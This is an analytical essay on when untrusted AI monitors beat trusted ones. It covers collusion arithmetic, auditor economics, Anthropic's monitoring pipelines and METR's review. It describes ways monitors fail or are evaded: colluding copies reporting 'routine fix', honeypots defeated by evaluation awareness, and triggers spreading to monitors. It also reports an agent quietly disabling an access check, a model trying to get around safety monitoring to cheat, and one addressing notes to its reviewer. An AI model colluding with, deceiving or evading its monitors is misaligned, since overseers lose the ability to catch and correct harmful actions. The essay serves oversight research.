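# When untrusted monitoring stops paying off as AI capabilities scale

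## Two ways to have one AI watch another

In untrusted monitoring, a capable AI model checks the work of another AI model, although nobody has established that the checker is honest. The usual alternative, trusted monitoring, uses a model, usually a weaker one, that its developer has good reason to believe will report honestly. Both are ways of supervising AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, running commands, editing files and calling other software with little human direction. Which kind of monitor works better depends on how capable the models are and how much anyone can know about their honesty, and both change as developers release stronger models.

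### Why people hand the watching to models

AI companies increasingly use agents for internal work, including safety research and the training of new models. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains that the companies worry a misaligned model (one with goals its developer didn't intend) could use this access for sabotage, for instance by undermining research into the risks of AI. Someone therefore needs to monitor what the agents do.

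A person can often oversee a chatbot, which gives one answer at a time, but agents are harder to oversee. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what an overseer would have to follow: the agent's written reasoning, the tools it picks and their inputs, its plans, its exchanges with other components, and its final output. This material arrives faster than anyone can meaningfully review it. When an agent keeps asking for permission, users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that people tend to trust AI systems more than is warranted, which is known as automation bias.

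OpenAI, writing about its own reasoning models, considers it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer, and expects that manual monitoring of agents "almost certainly won't scale". A company can deal with the length by hiring more reviewers, but that helps much less with the gap in skill, because the extra reviewers are no better at programming than the first ones.

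It is also unclear whether companies would pay. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) critiques Google DeepMind's argument that its models lack the ability to scheme against their developers. One of its objections is that review capacity is unlikely to grow with the volume of AI output, while the pressure to be productive favours looser oversight.

A model that reads transcripts doesn't get tired the way a person does, and a developer can run as many copies of it as it can afford. Agents also leave far more complete records than human employees. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds that continuous monitoring is feasible for agents, though it would be neither practical nor socially acceptable for human staff, and that automated tools could eventually monitor better or more cheaply than people. People are still involved, but they now read only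 what a model has selected for them.

### One session, two monitors

In an invented example, an engineer asks a coding agent to find out why a nightly data transfer keeps failing and to fix it. The agent is the monitored model, the AI model whose actions or reasoning somebody is checking. Over two hours it opens sixty files, runs several hundred commands and rewrites parts of four modules. Before most steps it writes out its reasoning in a chain of thought, the text a model produces before it acts or answers. Late in the session the agent finds a fix that works. It also changes how the program handles a rare error, so the program now skips an access check whenever that error occurs. The transfer runs and the tests pass.

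When the session ends, the company's software gathers the request, chain of thought, commands and edits into a transcript and sends it to a monitor with instructions on what to look for. This is called offline monitoring. Because the review happens after the agent has acted, it can prompt a repair but cannot stop the act. Some monitors see only the actions. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), a summary of a report from the UK AI Security Institute, rates the chain of thought as the most informative signal monitors currently have. It treats action-only monitoring as a minimum that is good enough where a harmful act is obviously incriminating. An edit to error handling is not obviously incriminating.

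The monitor returns a score, say from 0 to 100, with a sentence or two of explanation. A person reviews the sessions that score above a threshold and rarely looks at the others. For each session reviewed, that person decides whether the activity is a concern and what to do about it.

The company's choice of threshold determines the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. If the company runs 20,000 harmless sessions a week, a rate of 1% sends 200 of them to human readers, and some of those sessions are hours long. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary, puts the number of sessions that reach manual review at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at about 50 a week, after a second filter has removed many false alarms. With that many reviews, the company in this example could allow a false-alarm rate of 0.25%. A monitor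 can catch every bad session by flagging everything, so comparing two monitors means little unless both work at the same false-alarm rate.

Suppose first that the company uses a trusted monitor, a smaller model with a good record of honest reporting. It would catch something crude, such as a deleted log or a password sent to an outside address. But the access check fails only because of how the four modules work together, which the small model cannot follow. The edit looks like error handling, and the agent's chain of thought describes it that way. The monitor returns 8, and nobody opens the session. Lowering the threshold to 8 would not help, because thousands of ordinary sessions score about the same. The monitor misses the edit because of the capability gap, the amount by which the monitored model's ability exceeds the monitor's. This gap widens whenever the company upgrades its agent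 but not the monitor.

Now suppose the monitor is untrusted because it is a second copy of the model that did the work. It can trace the four modules and see what happens on the rare error. If it reports this, it returns a score of 90 with an explanation that points to the line, and an engineer opens the session the same afternoon. The company has then caught something the smaller model could not. But if the copy shares whatever disposition led the agent to make the edit, it may understand the edit and still write "routine fix" and return a score of 8.

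The engineer sees the same 8 whether the monitor did not understand or understood and stayed silent. Early experiments comparing the two set-ups showed a trade-off that *Model Organisms of Collusion* (2026) states in general terms: a stronger model can act in ways that a weaker monitor cannot evaluate, while an untrusted monitor closes that gap but may collude. The break-even collusion probability is the chance of collusion at which the untrusted monitor catches no more than the trusted one, and it can be calculated arithmetically.

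### Collusion, error and laziness

Collusion here means that a monitor recognises bad behaviour by the model it watches but returns a clean report anyway. This does not require a secret message, since two copies of one model may reach the same decision separately. Covert coordination is a broader term for model instances acting on a shared plan or signal that their overseers do not notice, whether or not one of those instances is a monitor.

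Many bad sessions could go undetected without any of this. The monitor may misread the code, and two models with similar training may misread it in the same place. Such shared mistakes, made without any intent to cooperate, are called correlated errors. In the invented session, the agent may have thought the skipped check was harmless, and its copy may think so too. A monitor may also be unintentionally lenient because of self-preference, a model's tendency to judge its own outputs, or those of its copies, too kindly.

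The monitor can also fail by not checking carefully. It may be able to follow the four modules but still return a low score because the agent's closing summary looks plausible. Mitchell and colleagues describe similar behavior in experienced developers, who treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct once it passes its tests. There is no particular reason to expect more care from a model with a very long transcript to read and a small computing budget.

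It is useful to distinguish these failures because they have different remedies. A more capable monitor should misread less. A monitor that checks too little may do better with shorter excerpts, or with more computing time and an instruction to trace every change. The natural way to reduce correlated errors is to use a different model, preferably one with different training. None of these remedies does much about a monitor that finds the problem and withholds it, and greater capability may only make such a monitor better at writing an innocent explanation.

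The failures are hard to tell apart afterwards, even in the agent's own conduct. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in which an agent that no automated monitor covered deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record. When a monitor stays silent, there is even less evidence, because investigators have to work out what it noticed but did not report.

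Developers therefore test monitors in advance with honeypots, which are planted test cases that look like real chances to misbehave or to overlook misbehaviour. The developer slips in transcripts that contain known sabotage and counts how many the monitor flags. This works reasonably well for error and laziness if the planted sabotage resembles real sabotage, because a monitor that can't follow the code, or doesn't read it carefully, will miss both.

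If the monitor is colluding, the test depends on the monitor being unable to tell which transcripts are planted. It therefore depends on the monitor's evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A colluding monitor with enough of this ability would report the planted transcripts and pass all the others, so its test results would look excellent. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, UK AISI's account of its own oversight report, the specialists interviewed disagree about whether honeypots that look for misaligned behaviour in a model yield meaningful evidence.

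### What makes a monitor trusted

Whether a model counts as "trusted" depends on the evidence people have about it, not on its size. A small model can lack that evidence as easily as a large one. It may have learned from the outputs of a larger model whose honesty is in doubt, or a capable agent may have written some of the software that runs it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* emphasizes the second concern, arguing that once AI systems contribute to the monitors, evaluators and logging systems that later oversee AI, oversight becomes "part of the attack surface" and is no longer an independent safeguard.

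A monitor is "untrusted" when there isn't a good enough reason to count on it to report everything it sees. It may still be honest, and may report everything for years.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) suggests what such a reason might look like. The company believed that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, had no dangerous coherent goals that would raise the risk of sabotage, and that its capacity for deception was not high enough to invalidate the company's evidence. The argument needs both beliefs, because good behaviour in tests is weak evidence if the model could have faked it. It therefore depends on a limit to what the model can do.

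Trusted monitors tend to be weak models because a clean test result is stronger evidence of honesty when the model is worse at deceiving its testers. The same result from a more capable model justifies less trust, so a developer that wants to trust a strong monitor needs some other way to establish its honesty. This trust is a matter of degree, and developers have to reassess it as models change.

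### What it means to stop paying off

Someone who says that untrusted monitoring no longer pays off may mean that it catches fewer bad sessions than a trusted monitor would at the same false-alarm rate. This can happen because collusion has become likely. The larger the untrusted monitor's advantage in skill, the more it can collude before it catches fewer bad sessions than the trusted one, so the claim can be true at one capability gap and false at another.

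The complaint may instead be that an untrusted monitor catches more than a trusted one, but not enough to justify the computing bill, the hours people spend on its flags and the work of building honeypots to keep it in check. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), on AI in government decisions, argues that an auditing AI could examine every case instead of a sample, especially if an audit costs less than the original decision, as it probably often would. That argument fits a small monitor reading a large agent's work. The saving shrinks if the monitor is as expensive to run as the agent, although reading a transcript should usually take less computing than producing one.

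Untrusted monitoring can also lose value because developers can no longer verify how well it works. The monitor may be cheap to run and still catch a great deal, but nobody can show that it does. A developer estimates its catch rate from honeypots, and perhaps from the monitor's own chain of thought. If the monitor can recognise the honeypots, and its chain of thought no longer reflects how it reached its verdict, the estimate is a poor guide to real sessions. UK AISI points out that developers do not routinely track many of the properties oversight relies on, so some oversight could be lost without anyone noticing. The developer may still have good reason to keep the monitor running, since it might catch something, but would have much less reason to cite it when arguing that an agent is safe to use with fewer people watching.

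## A simple model of the choice

In the simplest case, whether an untrusted monitor catches more than a trusted one depends on three numbers. The trusted monitor catches a share p of the agent's bad acts. The untrusted monitor, which is stronger, catches a larger share q if it reports honestly, but with probability c it colludes and catches nothing. Both monitors have the same false-alarm rate. The values below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for a real system.

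### The break-even point

The untrusted monitor catches a bad act only if it is honest and also spots the act, so its catch rate is (1 − c)q. It beats the trusted monitor when

(1 − c)q > p, which is the same as c < 1 − p/q.

The break-even collusion probability is 1 − p/q, which is about 33% when p = 60% and q = 90%. If a developer puts the chance of collusion at 20%, the untrusted monitor is the better choice because it catches 72% of bad acts, compared with 60% for the trusted monitor. At 40%, the untrusted monitor catches only 54%, so the trusted monitor is better.

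Now suppose the developer upgrades its agent and the untrusted monitor but leaves the trusted monitor as it was. The trusted monitor's catch rate falls to p = 0.30, while the untrusted monitor's falls only to q = 0.85 because the material it reviews is harder. The break-even probability of collusion rises to 0.65. A developer who put that probability at 0.40 should now switch to the untrusted monitor, which would catch 0.51 of attacks on average, compared with 0.30 for the trusted one.

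Stronger models may also be more likely to collude, but the untrusted monitor's lead shrinks only if collusion grows faster than weak monitors fall behind. If c was 0.10 before the upgrade, the untrusted monitor led by 21 percentage points. After the upgrade, c would have to reach 0.40 to bring the lead back down to 21 points, and 0.65 to eliminate it.

Break-even depends on the ratio of p to q, so it rises when the relative gap between the two monitors widens. If the agent becomes too capable for both monitors and p and q fall to 0.30 and 0.45, break-even returns to 0.33. The untrusted monitor's lead at c = 0.10 is then half what it was at the start, and whichever monitor is used misses more than half of all bad acts.

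Misreading, carelessness and self-preference all lower q, and only deliberate silence counts toward c. A colluding monitor might report small offences and hide serious ones, so its average catch rate would look respectable even though its catch rate for serious acts was zero. A developer should therefore estimate all three numbers for the most harmful acts.

The meaning of c is also ambiguous. It could be the probability that this monitor is a colluder at all, or the share of occasions on which a sometimes dishonest monitor stays silent. The two readings give the same answer for one bad act, but different answers if the agent tries again.

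### Repeated attempts

Suppose the untrusted monitor has probability c of being a colluder, and a colluder passes every bad act. Suppose also that the trusted monitor's misses are independent, so it has a 30% chance of catching the agent on each attempt. With p = 0.30, q = 0.85 and c = 0.30, the chance that each monitor catches the agent at least once is as follows.

| Attempts | Trusted monitor | Untrusted monitor | Break-even c |
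|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.17 |

The untrusted monitor is twice as likely as the trusted one to catch the agent on a single attempt, but less likely to have caught it after four or more. The trusted monitor catches at least one of n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. For the untrusted monitor, the probability is (1 − c)(1 − (1 − q)ⁿ), which can never exceed 1 − c because a colluding monitor never catches the agent. An honest untrusted monitor has almost certainly caught the agent by the third attempt, so further attempts add little.

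How much this matters depends on what the developer loses with each missed act. If a single act could do irreversible damage, only the first row matters. The lower rows matter if harm builds up slowly, as when an agent undermines a line of safety research over months, and if the developer withdraws the agent after the first catch. Even then, the case for the trusted monitor is weaker than the table suggests, because it tends to need several attempts to catch the agent. Over five attempts, stopping at the first catch, the trusted monitor misses an average of 1.9 acts and the untrusted one misses 1.6. The trusted monitor's average is not the lower of the two until the seventh attempt.

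Both assumptions behind the table are questionable. If an untrusted monitor stays silent on a random 30% of occasions, it catches the agent at least once in five attempts with probability 0.99, and there is no reversal. The table better fits a monitor with a fixed disposition to stay silent, learned in training and present in every copy. A disposition that appears only in certain circumstances would fall somewhere between these two cases.

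The assumption about the trusted monitor is shakier. In the earlier coding-agent example, the small monitor missed the disabled access check because it could not follow how four modules worked together. It would miss the same kind of edit every night. If all its misses are systematic like this, its catch rate stays at 0.30 however often the agent repeats the act, and the untrusted monitor remains ahead.

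In a more realistic, mixed case, the trusted monitor cannot detect 60% of the possible kinds of sabotage and catches the other kinds three times in four. Its average catch rate per attempt is still 0.30. But over five attempts of one kind, its chance of catching at least one rises only to 0.40, well below the untrusted monitor's 0.70, because in 60% of cases it misses every attempt.

If an agent causes harm by accident, or tries one method after another, the trusted monitor gets nearly independent chances to catch it. An agent that knows roughly what the monitor can follow will stick to the kinds of actions the monitor misses. The reversal is therefore most likely with clumsy agents and should become rarer as agents improve. A developer can test how independent the misses are by planting several versions of the same sabotage and checking whether the trusted monitor misses all of them.

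### Replacing a monitor or adding one

Instead of choosing one monitor, the developer could run both on every session and send a session to a person if either one flags it. If the strong monitor colludes, the trusted monitor still catches a share p of bad acts. If the strong monitor is honest, the pair catches at least q. With p = 0.30, q = 0.85 and c = 0.30, the pair catches between 0.69 and 0.79 of bad acts, depending on how much their catches overlap. If their misses are independent, the figure is 0.72. Even the low end of that range beats either monitor alone. Under the table's assumptions, the pair has a 0.95 chance of catching at least one of five attempts, so the reversal also disappears.

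Even if collusion were certain, the pair would catch 0.30, the same as the trusted monitor alone. Adding a monitor never lowers detection by itself, so the break-even formula applies only when one monitor replaces the other. A developer who is very unsure about c has a good reason to keep the trusted monitor.

The two monitors have to share the reviewers' time. The company has 20,000 sessions a week and people to read 50 of them, so if each monitor gets 25 of those places, both must flag less. Suppose this cuts the trusted monitor's catch rate from 0.30 to 0.22 and the strong one's from 0.85 to 0.80. If the strong monitor is honest, the company still catches far more than with the trusted monitor alone, but if it colludes, the catch rate falls by 8 percentage points. Assuming the two monitors' misses are independent, adding the strong monitor raises the expected catch rate as long as c is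 below about 0.87, a much looser limit than the 0.65 for replacing the trusted monitor.

The other danger is false confidence. A company that sees low scores from two monitors may cancel its spot checks or give its agents wider permissions. The pair's catch rate is unchanged, but the agents now have more chances to do damage, and the extra trust rests partly on a monitor that may be withholding what it finds. An economics thesis, *Internal controls, collusion, and hierarchical structure*, reaches a related result for human organisations. When employees can easily collude, adding an internal control can raise expected output but still reduce the combined payoff of the owner and the employees, because the collusion it makes possible does more harm than the control does good.

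### What economists know about corruptible auditors

Economists have studied a similar choice since the 1980s. Tirole (1985) argues in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* that coalitions inside an organisation can greatly reduce its efficiency by weakening supervision and communication. In the standard model, a principal owns the business, an agent does the work and knows something the principal doesn't, and a supervisor can find it out.

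A manager who could easily meet a high target claims the job is hard, and is paid 100 more than necessary as a result. He would lose that 100 if the supervisor proved this, so he will pay the supervisor up to 100 to report finding nothing. The owner can always outbid him by paying the supervisor 100 for the proof, but the owner then gains nothing, because the proof saves only 100.

Supervisors are still worth hiring because bribes are awkward to arrange, which Suzuki (2011), in *A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing*, models as a loss in value. If a bribe of 100 is worth only 60 to the supervisor, a reward of 60 is enough to buy an honest report, and the owner keeps 40. The owner sets an inefficiently low target for a manager who says the job is hard, so that a manager who could do better is less tempted to say the same. With a supervisor, the owner can set the target closer to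 the efficient level, and the improvement grows with the accuracy of the supervisor's information and the share of a bribe that is lost. Suzuki also assumes that the supervisor can hide proof but cannot forge it, so a colluding supervisor always reports finding nothing. This closely matches the colluding monitor's low score in the coding example.

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) gives a company's owner two auditors. The internal auditor costs nothing but may collude with the manager. The external auditor never colludes but is expensive. The best contract may use both, with the external auditor sent at random. The two auditors differ in cost and honesty in the paper, and the idea that the internal auditor also knows more comes from elsewhere in this literature. Suzuki, writing about Japanese companies, describes internal auditors with very good access to information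 and doubtful independence.

The random external audit adds an external monitor without replacing the internal one. Will (1998), in *External vs Internal Monitors*, also treats the external auditor as a way to keep the internal one honest while the internal one goes on gathering the information. Will then studies replacement, using a monitor whose effort makes its findings more accurate. An employee whose own job is at stake prefers a muddled finding to an accurate one that would lead to cuts. The employee doesn't lie but has little reason to look hard, so the owner does better with an outsider. If the employee would benefit from the change, the insider is the better monitor. The result fails if nobody can verify what a monitor reports.

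Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) find that when an owner cannot commit in advance to carrying out audits, an internal auditor whose independence is easy to compromise may be useless, even with very stiff penalties for fraud. This gives owners a reason to pay for independent external audits. In the simple model, this is the case where c has passed break-even and p is worth buying.

*On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996), by the same pair as the 1993 study, contains the closest match to c. In its model, the auditor is either honest or dishonest, and the owner doesn't know which. To prevent collusion, the owner must reward every auditor for refusing bribes, including the honest ones who would have refused anyway. It can be cheaper to pay no reward and accept that dishonest auditors will take bribes. Similarly, a developer who runs an untrusted monitor at c = 0.30 accepts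 some collusion in exchange for what the monitor catches when it is honest. This tradeoff is easier to accept for an owner who loses some profit than for a developer who might lose control of an important system.

### Bribes, punishment and identical copies

In most of these papers, the owner works out what the manager would pay the auditor to stay silent, then sets rewards and penalties so that the auditor does better by telling the truth. A developer can't calculate a bribe in this way, because two copies of a model may favour the same outcome without either paying the other. The developer can only estimate c or try to lower it through training.

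Economics has some precedent for collusion without a bribe. Acemoglu's *A Dynamic Model of Collusion* shows that a monitor and an agent can collude with no side deal if the monitor expects to gain from a continuing relationship and the agent can credibly threaten those gains. For example, an auditor might collude to keep a client. This auditor is still protecting its future income, so an owner could remove the motive by rotating auditors. Rotating copies of one model would not help if they all share the same disposition.

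Punishment carries over badly too. A company can retrain or withdraw a model that it catches, but it is unclear whether a model anticipates this the way a manager anticipates a fine. If it does, heavier punishment may backfire. In the 1993 paper, Kofman and Lawarrée find that a heavier punishment for the manager raises the bribe he is willing to offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. When the monitor is a copy of the agent, a company that catches the agent and retrains the model also retrains the monitor. The monitor then has a reason to stay silent even without a bribe, like Will's employee who might lose his job because of his own report.

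The random external audit depends on punishment. The expensive honest auditor in the economic models corresponds to a human reviewer in AI monitoring, because the honest but weak monitor is cheap enough to run on every session. Suppose the company spends 10 of its 50 weekly reviews on sessions picked at random. Each session then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being read by a human. Those odds might deter a manager if the penalty were more than 2,000 times what he stood to gain. If the threat of a penalty has no effect on an agent, the random reviews help only by catching misbehavior directly, and they catch very little.

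The analogy fails most clearly for identical copies. *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) models an owner who has no honest supervisor available and sends two identical corruptible ones to check on a manager. If their reports disagree, the truthful supervisor can prove which report is true and collects a reward, while the liar pays a penalty. Suppose the manager has 100 to spend on bribes and offers each supervisor 50 to lie, and the reward and penalty are both 60. A supervisor who expects the other to lie gets 60 for telling the truth and 50 for lying. One who expects the other to tell the truth gets nothing for telling the truth and loses 10 by lying. Telling the truth is better in both cases, so each supervisor deters the other from lying.

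Sending two supervisors every time is expensive. In the paper's model, the owner can send the second only sometimes, provided the owner occasionally tells the second supervisor that he is the second, without the manager knowing. An informed second supervisor would demand a larger bribe than the manager can profitably pay after bribing the first. So the owner gains by keeping the others uncertain about who knows what.

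The two supervisors are identical only in their abilities and incentives. Each has his own money and gains if the other is disgraced. The scheme also requires that they can't communicate, and according to the paper, collusion becomes more likely if the game repeats. Two copies of a model, by contrast, may have no separate interests, and they don't need to communicate to collude. The game would also repeat, because a developer would run them on thousands of sessions a week.

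A second copy therefore adds much less than a second supervisor. If collusion is a fixed trait of the model and c is 0.30, either all copies collude or none do, so no number of copies can catch more than 0.70 of bad acts. Two models with unrelated training, each with a 0.30 chance of colluding, would have only a 0.09 chance of both colluding, which raises the ceiling to 0.91. The gain in practice depends on how unrelated the training of any two strong models is.

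## The case for relying on capable monitors that might collude

If the chance of collusion, c, is small enough, the untrusted monitor is clearly the better choice. Suppose c is 5% and the untrusted monitor catches 91% of bad acts when it is honest. A trusted monitor would have to catch more than 86% to do better, which is hard for a weak model watching a much stronger agent. AI companies that use their own advanced models as monitors are in effect betting that c is small and that they would notice if it grew. Anthropic has published its evidence for that bet, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed some of it.

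### Strong monitors for strong agents

Anthropic has upgraded its monitors along with its agents. It used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to monitor the early deployment of Claude Opus 4, and Sonnet 4 to monitor the early deployment of Opus 4.5. Sonnet is a less capable line of models than Opus. By February 2026 Opus 4.5 was the monitor, and Anthropic called it more effective than either Sonnet monitor, without saying by how much.

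Anthropic's August report, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), describes two monitors, based on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. By then, employees were heavily using two stronger models for coding and other agentic work. Axios identified them in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) as Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2.

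| Main monitored model | Monitor |
|---|---|
| Opus 4, early deployment | Sonnet 3.7 |
| Opus 4.5, early deployment | Sonnet 4 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Opus 4.5 |
| Mythos 5 and Model 2, summer 2026 | Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 |

In each row the monitor and the agent are different models, although one company trained them all in broadly similar ways. Anthropic says in its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) that capability jumped more from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, than between earlier releases. The last row is therefore partly a step backwards, because an Opus 4.6 monitor is further behind Mythos 5 than Opus 4.5 was behind Opus 4.6. Even a company that believes in strong monitors may not use its strongest model as one, perhaps because reading so much traffic is expensive.

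Anthropic has little reason to rely on human review instead. Its coding agent, Claude Code, usually asks the user before running an unfamiliar command, but Anthropic found this check weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because of approval fatigue. Most users also let the agent change code without asking them.

In February, the Opus 4.5 monitor checked at least 10% of Claude Code's edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. For each sampled action, it also read the earlier actions in the session, so it covered more than 10% of the total. It raised about 10,000 alarms a week. A Sonnet 4.5 classifier removed common false alarms, another Sonnet-based tool summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

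Anthropic tested the first stage on planted sabotage. The monitor caught 91% of 187 synthetic sessions with subtle attacks, 100% and 98% of two smaller sets from outside researchers, and all five real sessions that staff had edited by hand. These results are a reasonable estimate of q for the first stage against sabotage of this quality. Older and weaker Claude models had generated much of the test material, and a stronger agent could probably produce better sabotage. Anthropic had not tested the Sonnet filter or the pipeline as a whole.

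OpenAI says it monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding agents' work, with review after about 30 minutes. With that much coverage, very few acts can go undetected because they weren't sampled, so most misses are due to the monitor or the people who handle its alarms.

### Why Anthropic considers collusion unlikely

Anthropic used Claude models as graders, scorers and monitors throughout the training and testing of Opus 4.6. It acknowledges that these models could have cooperated with Opus 4.6 to hide evidence of misalignment, but considers this unlikely.

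Its most direct evidence is manual review. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from important settings, such as the monitoring of training. They picked a substantial minority of these at random, by text search, or in other ways that did not depend on the graders' scores. A colluding grader cannot steer reviewers away from a transcript picked at random. The researchers did not find many important misses, and they found no sign that a grader had deliberately tampered with scores.

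Such a review can rule out frequent collusion more easily than rare collusion. At an assumed ten minutes per transcript, 40 hours would cover 240 transcripts. If 80 of those were drawn at random and one session in 200 contained a serious violation, the draw would have only a one-in-three chance of including one, and the reader would still have to recognise it. The reading was also uneven, as researchers looked at only a small handful of transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a hidden side task unnoticed.

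Anthropic also ran honeypots in which Opus 4.6 monitored another instance of itself, in situations where a misaligned model might deliberately overlook what it saw. The company observed nothing concerning, but it describes the samples as small, so the tests could have missed occasional collusion. For example, a monitor that colludes 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of passing ten tests in a row. Opus 4.5 did most of the grading, so the result also depends partly on whether Opus 4.5 graded honestly.

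The tests for self-preference are less direct, as Anthropic acknowledges. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed effectively none when they graded their own outputs, while Sonnet 4.5 showed a modest amount on ambiguous questions of quality. The models were told whose work they were grading, unlike in real use, and this may have made them take more care to be fair. In any case, self-preference would lower q, so finding none does not determine c.

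A more general argument probably supports a low c more strongly. Opus 4.6 still made mistakes with dates and accidentally deleted files, even in coding, where Anthropic had trained it most heavily. Anthropic doubts that such an unreliable model could hide a goal across many monitored interactions without extensive training in that kind of reliability, which it had not received. Anthropic makes this argument about the monitored model, but it should also apply to a monitor of similar ability. To collude consistently, the monitor would have to let every serious violation through in thousands of separate sessions without revealing the collusion in its chain of thought.

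The weakness in this argument is that collusion is easier than sabotage. Sabotage takes a plan, the right access and some luck, but a colluding monitor only has to give a low score to something that deserves a high one. If someone later notices, the low score looks like an ordinary mistake. A model that isn't capable enough to sabotage anything important could therefore still collude competently.

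Google DeepMind's argument that its models lack the ability to scheme depends on a similar limit, and the external reviewers cited earlier criticised that argument. A company that can show its models lack this ability gets a low c with little extra work, because a model that cannot deceive its testers is unlikely to collude reliably. But the company loses that assurance when its models become good at deception, and by then the trusted monitors may be too weak to take over.

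A developer also has some control over c through training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes an experiment in which the company trained an Opus-class model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. The same model before this training, and several of the company's public models, misbehaved less in simulated cybersecurity incidents. This suggests that some of the willingness to defeat oversight comes from faults in training that a developer can find and remove. The experiment tested agents, though, and a model that cheats for reward may not cover for other models when it acts as a monitor.

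Anthropic has caught one such fault in a production run. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, including on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. The company noticed because the notes were easy to see, and a model that had learned to influence its reviewers more subtly would have been harder to catch.

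### METR's objections

METR read an unredacted version of Anthropic's separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6, which makes nearly the same case as the February risk report. METR agrees in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It says it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

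METR was less satisfied with the evidence from honeypots, including those in which the model acts as a monitor. It expects models to recognise that the honeypots are artificial, so it does not consider the results very informative until Anthropic investigates how often models notice and whether this changes what they do. METR classed this as a significant issue, meaning that it creates real uncertainty without overturning the main conclusion. METR's verdict was "uncertain" on the broader claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its testers.

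Anthropic trusts its monitors mainly because people have spent dozens of hours checking their outputs, and partly because Opus 4.5 had behaved as expected in deployment. METR also thought the change from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 might be too large for the older model's behaviour to give strong assurance about the newer one. This did not matter much while Opus 4.5 was the monitor, but it does once Opus 4.6 takes over. By August, Opus 4.6 had several months of its own record, so Anthropic had less need to rely on Opus 4.5's. A company that wants a strong monitor for a new agent will often have to choose between a model with a long record and one capable enough to monitor the agent well.

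METR also objected that collusion could begin during deployment. Anthropic had argued that a misaligned session would struggle to spread its aims to others, because the agents can communicate only through plain text that monitors or employees see. METR considered it plausible that a signal or prompt capable of triggering misalignment in the agents would also work on the monitors. It rated this as a minor issue, but the possibility conflicts with the simple model's assumption that c is fixed before the monitor reads the transcript. A monitor could behave honestly in every test and become unreliable only when it reads a transcript containing the trigger.

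METR recommended raising Claude Code monitoring coverage from 10% to nearer 100% and having people deliberately try to defeat the monitoring. For important reviews, such as checking whether training environments reward power-seeking, it recommended using several different language models, ideally with human verification. This would reduce the risk that models collude or that a single model overlooks something.

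Anthropic revised its report after seeing an earlier version of the review, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones but kept its objection to the honeypots. Anthropic could veto publication of the review, an arrangement METR hopes to avoid in future. METR says the only redaction was to reword one minor point so that it revealed less about how Anthropic trained Opus 4.6.

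### What changed by August

Anthropic's monitoring had by then moved toward two of METR's recommendations. According to passages quoted by thezvi, the Opus 4.6 monitor covers most internal users and reads all output from the most common agent set-ups, provided the model has written out extended reasoning. The Opus 4.8 monitor reads the prompts as well as the outputs, but for only 25% of potentially harmful actions in common coding set-ups. People read about 50 sessions each week, up from 20 in February. A METR staff member also tried to defeat the system and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

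Both monitors are still Claude models. To use one with less closely related training, Anthropic would presumably have to show a competitor a lot of confidential code, which would make mixing models difficult in practice.

The new pipeline also had a problem unrelated to honesty. Its first stage did well in tests, but the filter after it, which cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, also threw out most of the true alarms in two cases. If a monitor catches 91% of bad acts and the filter keeps fewer than half of those, a person sees fewer than 46% of the bad acts. A company could pay for a much stronger monitor and lose most of the benefit to the filter.

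In August, Anthropic argued that to cause serious harm, a misaligned model would have to think about it and try often enough for the monitors to catch it at least once. As in the earlier table of repeated attempts, this argument works for an honest monitor whose misses are reasonably independent, but not for one with a fixed disposition to collude. If the monitor colluded, Anthropic would have to rely on other safeguards or on employees noticing.

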